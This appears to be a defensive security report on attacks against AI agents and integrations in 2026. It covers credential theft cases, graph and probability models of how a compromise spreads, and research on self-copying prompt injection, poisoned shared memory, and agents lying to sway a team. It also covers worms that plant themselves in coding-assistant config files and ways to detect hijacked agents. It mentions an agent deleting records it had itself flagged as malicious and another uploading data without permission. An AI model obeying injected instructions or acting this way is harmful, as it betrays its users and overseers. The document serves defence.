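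Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a script that started the theft. The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool used* quotes Binance as saying that the attackers reached an internal service for signing transactions and started transfers outside the normal withdrawal process. At least two trust relationships therefore failed. The AI tool let someone on one engineer's computer control other engineers' devices, and the signing service authorised transfers that had bypassed the normal process.

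The AI tool's role is the least clear part of the attack. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The attackers may have misled the tool's model with false instructions, altered its code or used it with the access of the engineer whose computer was infected. The press summaries do not specify which, or how much the tool could do without a person's approval. They also differ on what the tool gave the attackers access to. The National refers to two engineers' "wallets", whereas Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) refers to their systems. Control of the engineers' systems fits the later steps better.

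Most of the measures that limited the loss came after the theft. By the time Binance published its report, it had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45%, of the roughly $6.34 billion taken. It paid for the rest itself, so its users did not bear the loss. Replacing the first engineer's computer in June had removed one way in, but the attackers still knew whom to target next. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group. North Korea denies this.

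### Inside one organisation, under agreed rules and in the open

The Australian AI Safety Institute published research in August 2026 on how the risks of connected agents depend on who controls them. Solomon (2026), in *When AI agents interact*, summarises three settings:

| Setting | Example | Main difficulty | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside one organisation | A company's own agents work together | Safe agents can still form an unsafe system | Test the agents together as one system |
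| Between organisations with agreed rules | A business's agent orders goods from a supplier's agent | No single organisation governs all the agents | Agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation in advance |
| In the open | An agent looks for the best price on the web and meets unknown agents | Nobody can reliably tell who is on the other side | Expect attacks and limit what the agent can reach |

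The research is about agents, but the same distinction is useful for integrations. Cursor had chosen Fireworks as a supplier and decided which files to share with it. Their connection was therefore in the middle setting, where the two companies could have agreed in advance to keep credentials out of the shared files and to report a break-in within a fixed time.

Notion's experience shows why such agreements should cover warnings. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the morning after it received the first warning on 2 November. At first its developers thought only artificial test data had leaked. Fireworks warned on 6 November that real customer records were involved, and Notion did not have a confirmed list until 8 November. Uber had heard from its provider on 9 October, more than three weeks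 before Notion. The later attack on Fireworks' development machines may explain some of the difference.

Vercel's connection to Context.ai was closer to the open setting. Both companies were identifiable, but no contract set out what Context.ai would protect or whom it would warn. When Context.ai found the break-in in March, it informed one customer but not Vercel, which was not a customer. A company can therefore believe that it deals only with approved suppliers when its employees have connected it to others by giving outside applications access to their work accounts. Administrators can prevent this by requiring their own approval before an application gets such access.

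Solomon describes risks inside one organisation as easier to manage, because that organisation can set the rules and monitor every agent. Binance had this advantage and suffered by far the largest known loss of the four. This doesn't refute the ranking, because the amount stolen depended mostly on what the signing service controlled, and four cases are too few to show how often each setting fails. They do show that a company shouldn't leave an internal AI tool unchecked just because outsiders cannot normally reach it.

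### What the cases show about AI

AI appears in all four cases, but in different roles.

| Case | Where AI came in | Did the attacker mislead a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The vendor's product was an AI chat agent | No sign of it; the attacker used the tokens directly |
| Vercel | An employee gave an AI tool broad access to a work account | No sign of it; the attacker used a stolen token |
| Cursor | Records of coding agents' sessions contained credentials | No sign of it; the attacker used stolen keys |
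| Binance | An internal tool helped the attackers reach two engineers' devices | Unclear |

In at least three of the four attacks, the attackers succeeded without prompt injection. The same thefts would have been possible with an ordinary contact form in place of Drift, or an ordinary calendar app in place of Context.ai, if the replacement had the same permissions.

This fits an observation in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry. The paper describes extensive research on attacks against AI systems but relatively few documented incidents. Attackers prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers because these methods are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks tailored to a model.

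The two studies behind that statement date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies used agents. The comparison is also with attacks optimised against a particular model, which take skill and computing time. Prompt injection can be as simple as a few sentences in a support ticket, so the effort that tailored attacks require doesn't explain why injection is missing from these breaches.

Reliability is a better explanation. A model may ignore a planted instruction, but a valid token works every time, within its permissions, until it expires or someone revokes it. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that an attacker used one stolen key to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon's AI service in 30 hours, and about 90% of them succeeded. Fewer than a third of injections succeeded against Paul and Nandy's undefended agents. These rates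 measure different things, since the first leaves out the work of stealing the key, but they suggest why a thief who has a key would rather use it than try to manipulate a model.

Public cases may also make prompt injection look rarer than it is. A stolen token can leave traces such as an unfamiliar internet address, and a vendor that loses hundreds of tokens has to warn its customers. But a hijacked agent acts under its own name from its usual servers, so a company might record a fraudulent refund as an ordinary mistake. The four cases are good evidence that credential theft causes large breaches, but weak evidence about how much prompt injection goes unnoticed.

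Pustozerova and colleagues add that attacks aimed at AI deserve attention even while they are rare, because an agent's autonomy and abilities could make them more harmful. A similar argument applies to stolen credentials, since agents can make each token more valuable to a thief. An assistant that works across email, files and calendars needs permission for all of them, and an employee may find it easiest to approve everything, as happened at Vercel. The agent's records may then contain whatever its users type or its tools return. At Cursor, the credentials for the next step came from such records.

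Criminals use stolen keys to run AI models at the victim's expense or resell the access, a practice known as LLMjacking. Help Net Security describes a reseller called Jet Night that offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, when comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. In such attacks, criminals most often got in with a stolen cloud credential.

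In the autumn of 2026, this trade affected many of the companies that host AI applications. Infobae, citing Wiz, counts at least 14 platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November. In two cases that Wiz traced, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes of the theft, then waited several days before using them heavily. Wiz found no common flaw behind the incidents and too little evidence to attribute them to a single group.

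A single tool may manage a user's keys for several AI model providers. Attackers broke into one such tool, the coding tool OpenCode, on 16 October, and some users faced unauthorised charges of more than $1,000. In Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026), the head of a security testing company recommends separate keys for each project and spending limits set at the model provider, so that a thief with one key cannot run up an unlimited bill.

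There is fairly strong evidence that AI makes tokens more valuable, but most of it concerns broader permissions, secrets in agents' records and the resale of model access. It does not show that an agent's autonomy made a breach worse. In the Drift case, the thieves queried Salesforce themselves and did not need Drift's agent. The Binance case may turn out to be an exception if its investigators explain what the internal tool did.

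Attackers have also begun to use agents to steal the credentials. Amazon reported a campaign that ran from 3 October to 5 November 2026, in which agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, extracted their API keys and checked that the keys worked. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the stolen keys then paid for the model calls the agents needed to find more. The agents' records listed hundreds of targets, though Amazon cautions that not all of them were breached. If agents keep making credential theft cheaper in this way, attackers will have even less reason to choose a method that depends on manipulating a model.

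## How a compromise spreads from one component to the next

Transitive trust can expose people to companies they do not know. Many of Cursor's users had probably never heard of Fireworks AI, yet the attack that offered them a malicious extension began with the theft of a Fireworks key. An engineer can work out in advance how far such an attack could spread by drawing the connections as a graph. How far it actually spreads also depends on how often each step succeeds.

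### The shop as a graph

In a directed graph of the invented shop, an arrow from X to Y means that Y acts on something from X without a fresh check, so a compromise of X can pass to Y. Trust runs against the arrow, from Y to X. The shop has these links:

- order-lookup tool → support agent
- support agent → review agent
- review agent → payment agent
- chat service → customer database
- chat service → support agent

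Suppose the last link is new because staff have begun using the chat service to send instructions to the support agent, such as which customers to answer first.

On the graph, the blast radius of X consists of every component that the arrows lead to:

BR(X) = {Y : a path of arrows leads from X to Y}.

The table gives the blast radius from two starting points, first with every link in place and then with one removed.

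| Where the attacker starts | All links | Without support agent → review agent | Without chat service → support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-lookup tool | Support, review and payment agents (3) | Support agent (1) | Support, review and payment agents (3) |
| Chat service | Customer database; support, review and payment agents (4) | Customer database, support agent (2) | Customer database (1) |

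Before the new link, a thief at the chat company could only copy customer records. Now the thief can also obtain refunds, although nobody at the shop connected the chat service to the payment agent.

The shop can remove a link without cutting a connection. The support agent can keep sending summaries if the review agent looks up each order itself. But the review agent needs its own access to the order records, because using the same order-lookup tool would add a link from the tool to the review agent and restore the path to the payments.

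The calculation gives an upper limit, because an arrow means only that a compromise can pass. Arrows also differ in what they allow. The chat service's token lets a thief read the customer database but not control it, so the path normally ends there. It continues if the records contain passwords or keys, as the Salesforce records in the Drift case did.

### When a compromise grows and when it dies out

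A compromise can spread between agents in three ways. A message can carry the attacker's instructions, as when the support agent copies hidden text from a complaint into its refund summary. Hostile text can also stay in memory that several agents share and affect sessions that start weeks later. Finally, agents can confirm each other's false results. For example, the review agent accepts an order as real because the support agent mentions it, and the support agent then cites the approval as proof that the order existed.

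A simple condition describes whether the number of compromised agents grows. If each compromised agent contacts k peers and compromises each of them with probability p, it causes on average

kp

new compromises. The number grows if kp is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With four peers and p = 0.3, kp is 1.2, and the tenth round of spread adds about six agents on average. With p = 0.2, kp is 0.8, the tenth round adds about 0.1, and the whole outbreak averages five agents, including the first. A defence that lowers p only slightly can therefore make a large difference near the threshold.

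Because kp is an average, chance can end an outbreak while few agents are affected. If each agent has four peers and a 0.3 probability of compromising each one, an outbreak that starts from one agent still dies out about 60% of the time.

The condition assumes that every agent has the same number of peers, contacts each of them once, never runs out of uncompromised ones and succeeds with the same probability each time, independently of the other attempts. Real systems depart from this in several ways:

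- A team is finite, so growth slows as more of the peers are already compromised.
- An orchestrator may contact twenty agents and a sub-agent only one. The average of the two describes neither.
- Agents often run on the same model. A message that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so the attempts are not independent.
- Agents talk to each other repeatedly. At p = 0.2 per attempt, five independent attempts succeed at least once about 67% of the time.

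The condition is also a poor guide to small systems. Each agent in the shop's refund chain passes work to one other agent, so kp cannot exceed 1 and no outbreak can grow. But an attacker who has hijacked the support agent needs only two more steps to reach the payment agent. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 64% of the time.

### Messages that carry instructions onward

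In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) tested hostile text that an agent copies into its own output, so that the next agent reads it too. They hid the text in emails, PDFs and web pages. One agent read the document, then others in the chain, such as a summariser and an editor, reworked its output. For comparison, they also tested an injection that passed an instruction to the next agent but did not copy itself.

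Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation. The ordinary injection then struggled to get past the second agent, while the self-copying one could continue down the chain. When all agents shared the full conversation, copying still made attacks using scams, malicious links and false content more effective, raising their success rate by 13.9% for GPT-4o and roughly tripling it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In longer chains, copying made data theft slightly less successful, probably because the agents had to reproduce the text while also cooperating on a complicated task.

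The weaker model, GPT-3.5, resisted more of the attacks, but often because it did nothing or made an error. In the researchers' breakdown of failed self-copying attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. Once compromised, GPT-4o copied the text more accurately and carried out the attacker's task better than GPT-3.5 did.

Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced successful attacks by only 5%. When they combined it with an instruction never to modify the user's request, 3% of attacks succeeded. However, they wrote their attacks by hand, and they note that automatically generated ones can get past such defences.

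Two other experiments from 2024 used different carriers. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built a worm that passed between users' AI email assistants. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues used a single altered image to make agents that process pictures ignore their safety training, and estimated that it could reach a million agents. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) call the image study's setting abstract and unrealistic. All of these experiments are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they used.

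For a more realistic setting, Peigné and colleagues simulated a research laboratory with seven agents in different roles. Once normal work had begun, they sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents, chosen at random. They excluded the manager, which had authority over the others, and the agent that operated the laboratory's robot, which would probably have obeyed at once without spreading the instruction. The attack succeeded if the robot received a command to do something destructive.

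The researchers compared a safety instruction in every agent's system prompt with what they call a vaccine, a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also tries to stop the spread. In a separate test, they measured cooperation as the share of unusual but harmless requests that agents accepted.

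| Defence | Runs without the destructive outcome | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The safety instructions made agents much less cooperative, but the vaccines did not. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions stopped every attack, but the share of harmless requests the model accepted fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and to 16.7% with the active one. The passive vaccine also stopped every attack on this model and left its cooperation unchanged. Results varied a lot between models, and the instructions made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe.

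Peigné and colleagues provide better evidence of a trade-off between security and cooperation than Xu and colleagues did for their trust paradox, because they measured both. Their results also suggest that the trade-off comes from particular defences and is not inevitable. With 180 runs per defence, the active vaccine's lead over the instructions is too small to be reliable. Accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of how well agents work as a team, and the study tested only simple attacks.

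The agents mostly rewrote the malicious instruction to suit the recipient instead of forwarding it word for word, so a filter that searches for one known text would miss much of the spread.

### Memory that outlasts a session

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that met in random pairs. One compromised agent was enough to infect a whole town of ten by about the fifth turn and a town of 50 by about the eleventh. The spread was nearly exponential at first and slowed as uninfected agents became scarce.

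Agents in these towns met only one partner per turn, but the infection could grow because infected agents stayed infected and tried again with the next partner. Whether they did so depended on their memories. Before each conversation, an agent retrieved three memories, ranked by relevance, how recently it had last used them, and an importance score from 1 to 10 assigned by a language model. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average score of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. Adding wording that manipulated the scoring model raised the score to 10, and the infection took over the town. Each retrieval also marked the memory as recently used, which kept it near the top of the ranking.

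A real outbreak would probably spread more slowly than those in the towns, because the researchers infected agents by overriding their system prompts, and the agents had no user task that might have competed with the hostile text.

Each agent in the towns had a private memory. If agents share one, they don't have to meet, because every session that reads the memory counts as a contact. In the shop, suppose a hijacked support agent saves a note in a customer's file that refunds for this customer need no check. The note then reaches every later session that opens the file, and ending the first session does not help until someone also cleans the memory. (This differs from the "memory poisoning" that Safin and colleagues tested, in which a compromised routine replaced the reviewer.)

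Files can have the same effect. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas and goals that agents spread by openly persuading each other. Infected agents saved the ideas in files, so the ideas survived when the researchers cleared the agents' context windows. The ideas did not spread to agents with an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas. A specific warning like this can push kp below 1 with almost no effort, though the laboratory experiment suggests that a general warning to be suspicious may also make agents refuse legitimate work.

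### Agents that vouch for false results

An agent can spread a false result without receiving any hostile instruction, by trusting another agent's output. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes such cases in a benchmark of 300 attacks on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The paper tests ten models, from GPT-4 to small open-weight ones.

The table shows the average success rate in the AutoGen framework, calculated from the paper's results for each model. In one arrangement an orchestrator assigned the work, in another the agents took turns in a fixed order, and in the third each agent chose who went next.

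| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed order | Agents choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the user's request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instruction in a tool's output or other outside source | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent gives wrong or nonsensical answers | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Compromised agents work together | 4% | 13% | 3% |
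| Compromised agents contradict the others | 10% | 23% | 14% |

One bad agent derailed the team in nearly half of the cases. The scoring partly explains the low figures for agents working together, because in several cases one compromised agent completed its part but the other failed. Results also varied between models, with one reaching 34% when the agents took turns. In one test, an agent pointed out that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious, and then deleted them. The benchmark records whether the team as a whole did something harmful, not how many agents the attack passed through, so it can't be used to estimate p.

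*TAMAS* leaves open why a team gives in to a single member. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, a study from the German research centre CISPA that appeared at a machine learning workshop in July, offer a mathematical explanation. They borrow the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, which sociologists developed in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence each other:

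bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t).

The symbols have these meanings:

- bᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, expressed as a probability for each possible answer.
- sᵢ is the opinion it held before the discussion.
- γᵢ is its stubbornness, from 0 to 1, which pulls it back towards sᵢ.
- αᵢ, also from 0 to 1, is how strongly it keeps its current opinion instead of moving towards its peers.
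- wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to peer j. The weights an agent gives to its peers add up to 1, and Σⱼ means a sum over those peers.

Suppose three agents with equal weight discuss whether the shop owes a refund. Two honest agents start at a probability of 10%, with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, and an attacker always insists on 100%. For each honest agent, the average opinion of its two peers is 55%, so its own opinion after one round is

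0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.28.

After many rounds, both honest agents settle on a 55% probability that the refund is due. Neither has seen new evidence. Each has heard from the attacker and from the other honest agent, whom the attacker was also persuading. If the honest agents had no stubbornness (γ = 0), they would end at 100%.

Abedini and colleagues compared the equation with real discussions in which agents answered multiple-choice questions over ten rounds and reported their probabilities each time. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. They measured fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a prediction no better than the average. R² ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 when they fitted the equation to all the rounds, and from 0.766 to 0.968 when they fitted it to rounds 0 to 7 and predicted the last three. This is a good fit for such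 a simple equation, although opinions usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last ones easier to predict.

The attacker in these discussions defended a randomly chosen wrong answer. The teams had six agents, and the test used only questions that all of them got right without an attacker. Honest agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one 65% of the time when the attacker was at the centre of the team and all messages passed through it. The rate was 33% when every agent could talk to every other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a centralised team.

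These results help to explain why the orchestrator arrangement in *TAMAS* was the safest against malicious instructions from outside sources but not against those in the user's request. A central agent can limit what a compromised agent at the edge passes on, but compromising the central agent itself does the most damage. In the shop, this is a reason to protect an orchestrator more strictly than the agents it directs.

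Larger teams and more stubborn agents usually resisted an attacker better, but stubborn agents also find it harder to agree when they should. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried to make agents give less weight to an attacker. The system's owner set each agent ten questions with known answers, then told the others how far to trust it. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%. But when the attacker answered the ten questions correctly and only then began to lie, its success rate rose to 83%, because the other agents now trusted it. Checking a random 20% of later answers reduced the rate to 35%, still worse than the 19% without trust scores. A company that uses such scores therefore has to keep testing its agents on work that resembles the real task.

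### Package worms in 2026

The clearest real examples of self-spreading attacks in 2026 exploited trust in software rather than in agents' messages. Developers build programs from packages of reusable code, and npm is the main public registry for JavaScript packages. A company's computers often install new versions of a package automatically because the company already trusts the publisher.

Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how the original worm, Shai-Hulud, spread in September 2025. It stole a token for publishing packages, listed every package the token could reach, added malicious code to them and published new versions. It then stole more tokens from computers that installed these versions. Popular packages make k in the spread condition very large. If 10,000 computers install an infected package, the worm keeps growing even if only slightly more than one in 10,000 gives it a way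 into another equally popular package.

A new version of the worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, began on 11 May 2026 with TanStack, a family of packages for web development. A group called TeamPCP submitted a pull request that planted code in temporary storage used by TanStack's build system. Eight hours later, a maintainer merged a legitimate change, and the normal release process ran the planted code. The worm then collected tokens from the build machine and exchanged them for permission to publish, so the attackers did not need to steal a credential first.

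The resulting packages carried valid provenance records, which show where and how a package was built, even though the build had already been compromised. Similarly, a compromised review agent can put a valid signature on a false approval.

The attack soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI and UiPath, and the worm's source code became public the next day. In another wave on 19 May, attackers published 639 versions of 323 packages within an hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*.

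Miasma, a variant of the same worm, appeared in Red Hat's packages on 1 June after someone took over an employee's GitHub account. iTnews' *'Miasma' worm infests Red Hat npm packages* counts 96 infected versions of 32 packages, with a combined total of more than 115,000 downloads a week. Researchers explain in Help Net Security's *Red Hat npm packages compromised in new Mini Shai-Hulud malware wave* (2026) that each infected computer could start the next wave without the attackers' involvement. Red Hat removed most of the packages within two hours. It said the packages were only for internal development and that it had found no effect on customers.

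Within days, Miasma had reached 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories, which GitHub then disabled (Constantin, 2026, *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*). Microsoft warned a small number of customers who might have downloaded the affected tools, according to IT Pro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks*. The security company Cloudsmith told IT Pro that the worm exploited the trust between developers' tools, not a software vulnerability in GitHub or npm.

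Both worms also used AI coding assistants. A software project can include configuration files with commands that an assistant or code editor runs when a developer opens the project. Mini Shai-Hulud added itself to such files for Claude Code and the editor VS Code, so removing the infected package did not remove the worm. Miasma used seven configuration files, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*. Four were for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code, and the others were for package managers. Just opening an infected project could therefore start the worm. This is component tampering rather than instruction hijack because the program around the model runs the command, so the attack doesn't depend on the model following malicious instructions.

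An earlier worm did try to fool models. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a February campaign that used at least 19 packages. The malware connected coding assistants to a malicious MCP server, whose tools contained hidden instructions to collect keys and passwords. These instructions helped steal credentials, but the worm copied itself using ordinary code.

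*The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) reports that another wave of worm attacks, called ChainDrop, infected 444 packages in August. Together they had about two billion downloads a month, and some were components of many other packages. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that a known version of the worm reappeared in four npm releases in September. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such attacks as ordinary. Package and download counts are a poor measure of how many computers the worms infected, because many downloads are of clean versions or come from automated systems.

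### Self-replicating prompts outside the laboratory

Researcher Håkon Måløy's demonstration in Microsoft Copilot for Word is the closest known approach to a self-replicating prompt in everyday use. He hid instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. When someone used that document as a source for a new one, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file, which could then infect others. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, but two attempts to fix it failed. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Måløy published the finding after 144 days, without the hostile text, while the fault was still open.

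OpenAI found similar behaviour in simulations with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models. Agents copied injected text into their own emails and files, but OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tools (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such text. It already uses GPT-Red in training and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. If the same improvement applied to messages between agents, it would reduce kp from 1.2 to 0.2, but that test does not measure spread.

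In another 2026 experiment, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge built a worm that uses a language model to plan its attacks. It reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines in an isolated network. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) explains that the worm breaks into computers through known vulnerabilities and weak settings. Unlike in the experiments above, the model is the attacker's tool, and the worm can spread without any agent accepting a message.

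Neither Måløy nor OpenAI reports a self-replicating prompt spreading among real users. Such an outbreak could be hard to notice, because the copies vary and the agents use their own accounts. But these outbreaks may also be rarer than package worms, because code copies itself exactly and runs the same way on every suitable computer, whereas a model may ignore the hostile text or garble it. The Copilot attack also depends on people reusing documents, which slows it down. An agent that opens shared files and writes new ones by itself would remove that delay.

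## Detecting a compromised agent that holds valid credentials

Security teams often catch a hijacked user account because someone uses it in a way its owner would not. Agents and integrations provide fewer such clues. When hidden text in a complaint misleads the invented shop's support agent, the agent still works from its usual server, under its own name and within its permissions. The shop then has to judge the agent by its actions, which is difficult because harmless actions vastly outnumber malicious ones and can also look odd.

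### Signals of a hijacked user account

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, which looks for suspicious logins, uses most of the familiar signals. It reports impossible travel when an account is active in two places too far apart for anyone to have made the journey in the time between. It also flags new countries and, after at least five days of learning a user's habits, unfamiliar devices, browsers and networks. Users can refuse and report a second-factor prompt they did not cause. Odd working hours are another common clue, although Microsoft does not list them as a separate signal.

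| Signal | Stolen token of an integration | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| New device or place | Often useful, because a service usually calls from a few known servers with the same software | No use, because the attacker supplies text and never connects as the agent |
| Impossible travel | Rarely useful, because one service may run in several countries at once | No use, because the agent stays where it is |
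| Odd hours | Useful only if the integration runs on a fixed schedule | Little use, because the agent works whenever customers write |
| Failed second factor | No use, because the user passed that step when approving the connection | No use, because the agent never faces one |
| A person who can be asked | Some use, because the vendor knows whether it has moved its servers | Little use, because the agent's owner did not choose its individual actions |

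Microsoft notes that the identities applications use to log in cannot complete a second authentication factor. This is a serious loss for detection, because a user refusing a login prompt is one of the clearest warnings that somebody else has their password.

If the shop asks a hijacked support agent why it requested a refund, the agent may describe the refund as part of its job, because the hidden text presented it that way. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentSpy* that an agent's own record of its steps is evidence only as far as the agent cooperates.

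### What each kind of compromise changes

Credential theft is the easiest of the three to notice from a login. For service accounts and other application identities, Microsoft learns the normal sign-in pattern over 2 to 60 days, then flags sign-ins with an unfamiliar IP address, country, client program, credential type or target. These signals are useful for thefts like the one at Drift, where an IP address helped identify the attacker at one customer. Microsoft also searches sites such as GitHub for leaked credentials that still work, which can reveal a stolen key before anyone misuses it.

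These signals can miss attacks and raise false alarms. A thief who uses the token from inside the vendor's own systems connects from the usual address. False alarms can occur when an honest vendor moves to a new hosting company and its address changes, and Microsoft warns that an authorised configuration change may also set off the alert.

An instruction hijack changes none of these properties. The support agent sends the £900 refund request from the same server, through the same tool and in the same format as its other refund requests. Only the amount and the reason are wrong, and a login record contains neither.

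A tampered component may behave normally except in one respect. Suppose an attacker alters the shop's order-lookup tool so that it invents an expensive order for one customer number. The tool answers every other query correctly and the agents that use it behave as before, so watching the agents is unlikely to reveal the change. The shop would do better to compare the tool's code with the version it approved, or a sample of the tool's answers with the order database. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, tools may also act outside the part of the system that a company monitors.

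### The procurement agent with legitimate-looking logs

In the same agencies' example of the purchasing agent, an attacker compromises a minor tool, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The organisation had checked those permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents had come to rely on its output. The attack triggers no alerts, and because the actions run under a trusted agent's identity, the audit logs appear legitimate and delay detection.

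In this scenario, the log correctly records that the procurement agent approved the payments, and the agent had permission to do so. An auditor who checks names and permissions will find nothing wrong. Comparing the approvals with the agent's past behaviour may not help either if it approves payments every day. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that when an attacker impersonates an agent, tools tuned to normal behaviour can also miss the deception until a confirmed anomaly surfaces.

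The organisation could still notice the fraud by comparing each payment with records the agent does not control. For example, it could check whether an employee had ordered the goods or whether the supplier's bank details had changed shortly before the payment.

### What to watch instead

Five kinds of behaviour are more informative than the login:

- **Tool calls outside the task.** A customer asks for a delivery date, and the support agent requests a refund.
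- **Unusual sequences and volumes.** An agent that normally opens one customer record per conversation opens 3,000, or reads a record and then emails its contents.
- **New destinations.** An agent or integration sends data to a website it has never contacted.
- **Changed permissions.** An agent gains a role, adds a login key or creates a sub-agent with wider access.
- **Actions that originate in untrusted text.** The £900 appears in the customer's complaint but not in the order record.

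A monitor that reviews the whole session can detect a harmful action that would be harmless in another context. In an example from *HARDE* (2026), a user asked an agent to upload new files to a GitHub repository. One of the files contained an instruction to invite an outsider to the project. A fixed rule might have allowed the invitation, since inviting someone is an ordinary action, but the user never asked for it. The monitor traced the invitation to the file and blocked it, and the agent then finished the upload.

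Tracing becomes harder when an agent mixes the attacker's steps with the user's. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that downloads a software release and uploads it elsewhere, as its user requested. Between these steps, text on the download page leads it to register the attacker's login key and erase its own working memory. The paper's method links each tool call to the information that prompted it, then works backwards from a suspicious call. In logs that also contained 9,000 ordinary tool calls, it correctly identified 94.17% of the time where the hostile text had entered. Someone still has to notice the suspicious call first, so the method helps explain an alert but does not replace the detector.

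An agent's log can also omit the most important part of an action. If the agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the log may contain only a single command. Bühler and colleagues therefore record activity in the operating system, including every program started, file opened and host contacted. They tested fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys, against malicious skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The rules caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

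A correct alert does not always mean there is an attacker. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent uploaded data to a public text-sharing site without permission. The agent already had the correct data and uploaded it only to get a web address it could cite. A rule against new destinations would have caught the upload, but the company would still have had to work out whether somebody had hijacked the agent.

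### Microsoft's risk signals for agents

In May 2026, Microsoft's Entra ID Protection had six preview risk signals for agents. Microsoft establishes each agent's normal activity, then looks for departures from it.

| Signal | What sets it off | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets something it does not usually use | A stolen credential, or a hijack that goes beyond the agent's normal job |
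| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | An attacker's automated tools |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach something it has no permission for | A thief trying a stolen token in different places |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent acts for a user whose account looks compromised | A hijacked user account behind the agent |
| Threat intelligence | The activity matches a known attack pattern | An attack that Microsoft has seen elsewhere |
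| Confirmed compromised | An administrator confirms the compromise | Nothing new, since it records a person's conclusion |

None of Microsoft's six signals for agents concerns an unfamiliar place or device, unlike the signals for people and service accounts. The six are better at detecting stolen credentials than hijacked instructions. The false £900 refund would probably trigger none of them, because the support agent would use its normal tool the normal number of times. Microsoft also calculates all six offline, so they may arrive after the harmful action.

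### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day, of which 5 are malicious. A detector catches 95% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces

- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true alerts
- 49,995 × 0.01 ≈ 500 false alerts.

The detector is accurate by most standards, but harmless calls are 10,000 times as common as malicious ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is genuine. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, a day's alerts take about 42 hours to check.

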